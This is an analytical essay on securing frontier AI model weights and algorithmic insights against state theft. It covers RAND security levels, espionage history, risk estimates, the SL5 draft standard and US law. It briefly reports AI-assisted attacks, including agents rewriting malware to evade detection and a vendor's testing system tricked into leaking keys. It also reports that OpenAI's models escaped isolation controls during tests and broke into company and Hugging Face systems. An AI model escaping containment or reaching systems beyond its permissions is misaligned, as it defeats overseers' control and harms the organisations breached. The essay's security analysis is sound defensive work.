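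The 2020 article estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower in 1989. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) values the spying at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality items, and the gain was larger in sectors already close to West Germany's level.

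In the 2017 version, sectors that received more stolen information gained from it but did less research of their own, as measured by patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had called the program a failure partly for this reason. Glitz and Meyersson disagree because the gains outweighed the loss, though East Germany still ended the Cold War far behind.

These barriers protect weights much less than they protected the F-22. A stolen model is closer to the finished aircraft than to its blueprints, and the thief can copy it for free. Running a model takes skill, but thousands of companies already run models with published weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability." The thief is limited mainly by how many chips it has.

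A thief who wants to build the next model still needs know-how, because weights reveal only some of the methods behind them. If the East German pattern holds for AI, a country whose labs are already near the frontier would gain most from stealing the remaining methods, and a few valuable items would account for most of that gain.

### Algorithmic insights

A thief who steals algorithmic insights gets the recipe for training a model. The code for a whole training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines, but 50,000 lines take up only about two megabytes, which can be sent in 16 seconds at one megabit a second. An upload limit that would delay the theft of weights for months does almost nothing to protect insights, many of which are short enough to say aloud.

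RAND built a separate scale for protecting insights, based partly on a 2025 workshop with 20 experts. It has the same five classes of attacker as the scale for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the matching level for weights. The table gives some of the measures each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
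| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on the network and on important computers |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Research shared only within the teams that need it, encrypted storage, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, monitoring of staff behavior |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading states | Offline networks, encryption between compartments, two-person access, strict rules on foreign travel |
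| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, security clearances, living quarters on site |

At SL2, a lab can keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks. It can't confine ideas to servers, because researchers need to know them to do their work. It can only reduce the number of people who know each idea, by dividing staff and files into compartments sealed off from the rest of the lab.

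Strong protection is expensive and can slow research. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the first two security levels but disagreed about the measures that slow research down. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartments used in government programs would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. Oppenheimer objected to compartments at Los Alamos for the same reason, and the resulting openness helped Klaus Fuchs spy for the Soviet Union.

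RAND's experts worried most about people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. A coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code adds a new problem, because it may show an employee something from a compartment the employee isn't in.

Some insights are less useful to a thief because they apply to only one kind of model or chip, or are hard to use without a large team. A lab also has less reason to protect an idea that competitors are about to find. So a lab might reasonably aim to protect its weights at security level 4 and its insights at level 2, as RAND suggests.

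### AI on both sides

Attackers now use AI at every stage of a break-in. One group described in Anthropic's September report matches Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that read Microsoft executives' email. The group used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware and to rewrite the malware until they didn't. It also stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and worked out the design and suppliers within several days, including details of a product the company hadn't announced. This small example suggests that AI may be weakening the know-how barrier as well.

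A Chinese-speaking group that included at least two undergraduates had AI agents look for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, but those were flaws that hackers had used in real attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A third group, made up of Russian-speaking criminals, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says all of them failed.

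Anthropic can report only the misuse it caught, and none of these hackers used its strongest models. Their methods were also familiar. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, notes that stolen credentials and unpatched devices appear throughout the report. The main change was speed. One breach went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours, whereas DigiNotar's intruder took two weeks to cross the company's network in 2011.

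An AI agent can't send a terabyte over a one-megabit connection any faster than a human can, so large weights still take just as long to copy. But an intruder who needs only hours to reach the weights leaves the defender very little time to act before the copying starts. Strict limits on outgoing bandwidth are therefore more valuable than before, and small secrets are even harder to protect.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported much the same pattern. It had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers used no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). They combined hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

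A week later the agency was more worried. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test had no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in, which is much closer to what a state hacker does.

AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says it is letting people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month. In early November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws.

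A fix protects only the firms that install it, and the Canadian telecoms company that Salt Typhoon broke into had left a known flaw unpatched for about sixteen months. AI labs should do better than that, because they have skilled engineers and stronger models than their attackers can buy. They can also search their own private code for flaws, which outsiders can't easily do. My guess is that AI helps careful labs defend against zero-days and helps attackers exploit anyone who is slow to update. AI helps labs much less against a bribed employee.

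### How quickly does a stolen model lose value?

Model weights lose value faster than most industrial secrets. From 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, training an equally good model two years later would take an eighth of the computing power. If GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, an equivalent would cost about $10 million two years later, even if chips became no cheaper, so a thief who waited that long would save much less money.

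Stolen weights also lose value while they are being copied. Copying a terabyte at one megabit a second takes 93 days, during which the cost of training an equivalent model falls by about 23 percent. If the lab replaces its best model every six months, even a thief who starts copying on the day of release will have the lab's best model for only about three months. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, the stolen copy is worth almost nothing.

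Older secrets kept their value much longer than model weights do. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China was still trying to match it in 2018. A firm with a 10 percent chance of losing its secret each year has an 88 percent chance of losing it within 20 years. If the secret matters for only one year, the chance of losing it in that time is 10 percent. But an AI lab soon has another model to protect, so it faces the same risk again every year.

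Some of a model's value also doesn't depend on competitors. A model that can help make a biological weapon is no less dangerous after three years, and the thief can remove its safeguards. Its hacking skills may become less useful as people fix the flaws it can find, but only against systems that someone keeps updated. A model that can do AI research may keep its value longer, because the thief can use it to help build its successor.

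## How likely is an AI lab to hold out on its own?

How likely a lab is to hold out depends mostly on how hard a state tries. Suppose a leading state makes one lab's secrets a top priority for two years, with roughly the 1,000 people and $1 billion that RAND assumes for its strongest attacker. The lab starts at roughly SL3, where the December 2026 assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic. It gets no special government help, though it can call the police, and the FBI may warn it, as it warns other companies. The lab fails if the state gets a usable copy of its best model's weights or the main methods for training that model.

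### How a yearly risk adds up

If a lab has the same chance *p* of losing a secret every year, its chance of losing it at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 15 percent a year, the chance over three years is about 39 percent. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of *n* labs loses its secret in a single year.

| Yearly chance of loss | Loss within two years | Loss within three years | At least one of four labs in one year |
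|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 15% | 28% | 39% | 48% |
| 30% | 51% | 66% | 76% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 70% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

The last column matters when four labs hold equally valuable secrets, because the thief needs to steal from only one. It assumes that the labs' risks are independent, which isn't quite right, since labs share cloud providers, chipmakers and a lot of software. If one shared weakness decided the outcome, the four labs would all keep their secrets or all lose them, and the chance of at least one theft would fall from 48 percent to 15 percent.

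The years aren't independent either. An average annual risk of 30 percent might describe a group in which half the labs have a 5 percent risk and the other half 55 percent. A lab picked at random would then have a 53 percent chance of losing its secret within three years, compared with 66 percent if every lab had a 30 percent risk, because most of the badly defended labs would lose theirs in the first year or two.

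### Which yearly risk fits the record?

| Record | Known losses per year | Why the figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rich cryptocurrency exchanges, 2025–26 | 3–8% | The number of exchanges is a guess |
| Weights at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022–26 | 0% | A theft could still be secret |
| Technical information at the same three labs | 13% | Only one of the two thieves had a proven link to a state |
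| Microsoft, 2020–26 | 43% | Microsoft is on the list because it lost |

The three labs have about 15 lab-years between them and two known thefts of technical information, the files Linwei Ding took from Google and the posts from OpenAI's staff forum. That is about 13 percent per lab per year, or 27 percent if only half of such thefts become public. No loss of weights is known over those 15 lab-years, which is compatible with a risk of up to 20 percent a year, or 40 percent if half of thefts stay hidden. Microsoft's three losses are the source code in the SolarWinds campaign, the signing key, and the source code that Midnight Blizzard reached in 2024.

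These counts support a roughly 5 to 15 percent chance per year that a lab's weights are stolen when states divide their attention among many targets. The test assumes much more effort, so the chance should be higher, but how much higher is a matter of judgment. RAND's experts gave its strongest attacker a high chance of success on about half the routes to the weights, but only against a company with basic protection. Asher Brass argued on the forum LessWrong that even a lab at SL4 should expect to lose its weights if a state that capable made stealing them a top priority. The leading labs are about one level below SL4.

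Some evidence suggests that a lab might hold out. Weights are large, which makes them harder to steal. No state break-in to Google's corporate network has become public since 2009, and GCHQ failed to get Pakistani SIM keys that it badly wanted.

A reasonable estimate of the risk that a lab's weights are stolen is 30 to 60 percent a year, or 51 to 84 percent over two years. At 40 percent a year, the two-year risk is 64 percent, so the lab has about one chance in three of keeping its weights. More than half of that 40 percent is a judgment about how much being a top-priority target adds to the risk. A reader who thinks it adds little could use 15 percent a year, which gives the lab a 72 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years. If the lab improved its security and cut its yearly risk from 40 to 20 percent in the second year, the two-year risk would fall from 64 to 52 percent.

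The chance of a lab losing algorithmic insights to a state looks closer to 60 to 80 percent a year, or 84 to 96 percent over two years. Ding took files from Google without a spy agency's help, and a state can also collect insights piece by piece from several employees. Even some of the methods would be useful to a thief, so the amount lost may matter more than whether the lab loses any.

### Why many experts think labs need a government

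In a 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, put most labs at SL2 to SL3 and thought SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. He concluded that government involvement was probably necessary, because the government has expertise and companies have too little incentive to pay for the security themselves.

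Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that most attempts to secure systems as complex as modern AI systems have failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project. The Linux kernel, just one component of a modern AI system, has more than 20 million lines of code.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about its security, made the same case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A security expert had told him that even after an all-out private effort to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if that were its top priority, and that reducing the chance to single digits would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that this is because only a government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and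 draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access. She also thought they needed classified threat assessments, which a company cannot buy.

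The weakest part of this case is the probability, which comes from one unnamed expert. Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and no public evidence shows a leak on that scale, though one could still be secret. Government help would not solve the insider problem, as the leaks from the CIA and the NSA showed.

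Aschenbrenner himself thought private companies could probably defend against ordinary economic espionage if they tried, and that China was not yet making its most extreme efforts. So the claim that labs can't protect their secrets alone is strongest for attacks that a state makes a top priority, and much weaker for the kind that most firms in the historical record faced.

### What a large program would involve

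In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government spend two to three years developing ways to protect AI systems at SL5. Government agencies would first build small secure data centers that can run models but not train them. Full-scale centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and the labs would have to fix the weaknesses these agencies found.

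Nevo mainly argues for building the tools for SL5 so that labs have the option to use them. They would not have to switch on every measure at once, so doing so would not by itself slow AI progress. But without the tools, a country that suddenly needed SL5 would be years away from it.

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from the labs, government specialists and data-center operators. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare.

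| Measure | What it is meant to stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A network with no outside connection, possibly across several sites | Remote hacking | It can't serve the public |
| Weight enclaves, sealed areas of that network that run only tested and signed code | Malware near the weights | No experimental programming inside; training across several sites may be impossible |
| A hardware cap on data leaving each enclave | Bulk copying, even if nobody notices it | Results have to be much smaller than the weights |
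| Two-party approval for sensitive operations, with a top-tier custodian for any involving weights | One thief or one hacked account | Several insiders may cooperate |
| Five staff tiers, with a disclosure form like the one for government clearances | Planted or bribed employees | A company can't search classified files |
| Shielded, windowless rooms with no wireless devices and at least two people present | Eavesdropping and lone insiders | Construction takes years |
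| Chips that hide the weights from the computer they sit in | Hacked servers and dishonest data-center staff | Today's chips fall short |

The cap on outgoing data does the most to protect weights because it works even if every other measure fails. A cap of about 127 kilobits a second, or 1.4 gigabytes a day, would make a terabyte take two years to copy. At four bytes a token, that allows about 340 million tokens of answers a day. A thousand researchers would get 340,000 tokens each, which isn't much for someone running a team of AI agents. If a thief could round the weights to a quarter of their size inside the enclave, the cap would have to be four times tighter to keep the two-year delay. The draft suggests stripping out a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or keeping the heaviest users of data inside.

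Chips may be the hardest item to get on time. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. Labs have to persuade chipmakers to add the missing features years before a chip goes into production. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also favors hardware protection and calls defending weights against top attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

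The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch it on within six months. That timing is tight because the draft's main use case is a lab close to automating its own research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Thiergart said in 2025 that labs were not on track to have the option. Arnold (2025) warned in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build. If the annual chance of theft is 40 percent, a lab that waits for an emergency before switching on SL5 has a 23 percent chance of losing its weights during the six-month changeover.

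The draft leaves open whether a company can vet its own people well enough without classified contracts or a new law. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but lists the value of this as an open question. A government could add something in both areas that a lab can't supply. If the whole program cut the yearly risk to 5 percent, the chance of loss over two years would be about 10 percent, close to the single digits that Aschenbrenner's expert thought only a government project could reach.

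### Can labs get there by themselves?

Labs' money and talent are the first reasons for optimism. Leading labs can afford better security than almost any firm in the historical record, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard. Labs can also gain some of the government's expertise by hiring from US intelligence agencies.

Labs can also reduce the number of people who know each secret. Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and he thought a lab could vet and monitor that many closely. He compared labs with quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

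A lab can also require more approvals. A reader of Ladish and Heim suggested requiring more approvals than the number of moles the company expects in the worst case. Nevo's example of 50 people, each with a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, gives one expected mole. The chance of at least two is about 26 percent, and the chance of at least three is about 8 percent.

AI may help defenders too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage. Labs have the strongest models before anyone else, so they should benefit first.

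Each of these advantages has a weakness. Trading firms show that well-paid people can keep secrets from competitors, but there is no public case of such a firm keeping a secret from a state that had made stealing it a top priority.

A lab's own AI models can also be a security risk. OpenAI reports that during its own security tests in 2026, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spy who gained control of a lab's agents might be able to do the same. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test and approve them first.

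The labs' basic security also leaves room for doubt. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the Hacktron team broke into OpenAI this year by taking over two employee accounts.

The optimistic case is much stronger for weights than for insights. A lab can build enclaves and cap outgoing data without anyone's permission, and these measures work against any hacker who has to use the network, however skilled. If they cut the yearly risk of theft to 15 percent, the lab would have a 72 percent chance of keeping its weights for two years. Insights have no comparable protection, and labs have limited legal means of monitoring the researchers who know them. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois as states where privacy law may restrict monitoring.

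### Is perfect secrecy the wrong aim?

Some people think labs shouldn't try to be fully state-proof, because rivals will catch up anyway and strict security is too expensive. Distillation supports the claim that rivals will catch up. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that it is the core of the accused Chinese companies' AI strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper. A company that can learn that much from a model's answers has less need for the weights. Better training methods also keep making it cheaper to match an older model.

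Second, a lab that works in windowless rooms on an offline network, with two people approving every sensitive step, will produce less. Rosen expects the measures she recommends to slow development. If only one lab adopts them, it falls behind its American competitors, and the model most worth stealing may then belong to a less secure lab.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows labs down but thinks the delay is worthwhile. He argues that the United States is better off with 90 percent of normal progress, all of it adding to its lead, than with full progress that a rival steals. He also argues that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months does not. China might steal a model, but so might Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could use it even if the United States stayed ahead of them.

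The two sides disagree largely about how much a thief can do with one stolen model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its foreign rivals, and strict security slows it by 10 percent for two years, so it loses 2.4 months of progress. Suppose the security also cuts the chance of losing the weights from 64 to 10 percent. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the security saves about 6.5 months on average. If a theft would erase only a third of the lead, because the thief has too few chips or can't build the next model, it saves about 2.2 months, slightly less than the lab loses by slowing down.

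For a model the public can already use, the skeptics are probably right that extreme secrecy does more harm than good. Their case is much weaker for unreleased models. According to Mehta, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks and national security. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and a spy agency could use such software immediately. A model that can automate AI research would be at least as valuable, because the thief could use it to build the next model.

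Harjas concludes from the same problem that labs should instead stop pushing the frontier until they are secure against states. Labs often justify racing by the need to stay ahead of China, but Harjas argues that racing doesn't produce a lead if China can steal the result. Although a pause would slow labs by far more than 10 percent, they wouldn't have to depend on a security program that may arrive too late.

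### Who pays, and what the law requires

A lab pays for all of its security but bears only part of the loss from a theft. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw doesn't affect the lab's profits in peacetime. He adds that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost an AI lab $10 billion and the rest of the country $90 billion, and that a $20 billion security program would lower the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. The program would prevent an expected $50 billion in losses for the country as a whole but only $5 billion for the lab, so a lab that counts only its own losses wouldn't pay for it.

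State laws do little to close this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of an SL5 program. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a spy agency would probably not qualify.

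New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but the company still chooses what to promise and can word its promises vaguely.

No federal law sets a minimum level of security for weights. An export rule from January 2025 would have controlled where companies could send the most advanced closed weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that data centers are not officially critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them and coordinating with the industry.

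The government has started writing technical guidance that might help settle whether labs have reached SL3. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, held a workshop whose program included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centers. NIST has also published its own draft recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but companies don't have to follow them.

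Binding federal rules are still proposals. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give NIST, the national laboratories and the security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. Protection for model weights would depend on the safeguards the agencies attach to each level.

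OpenAI has asked governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A rule that applied to every American lab would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, though not the disadvantage relative to foreign labs that don't have to follow it.
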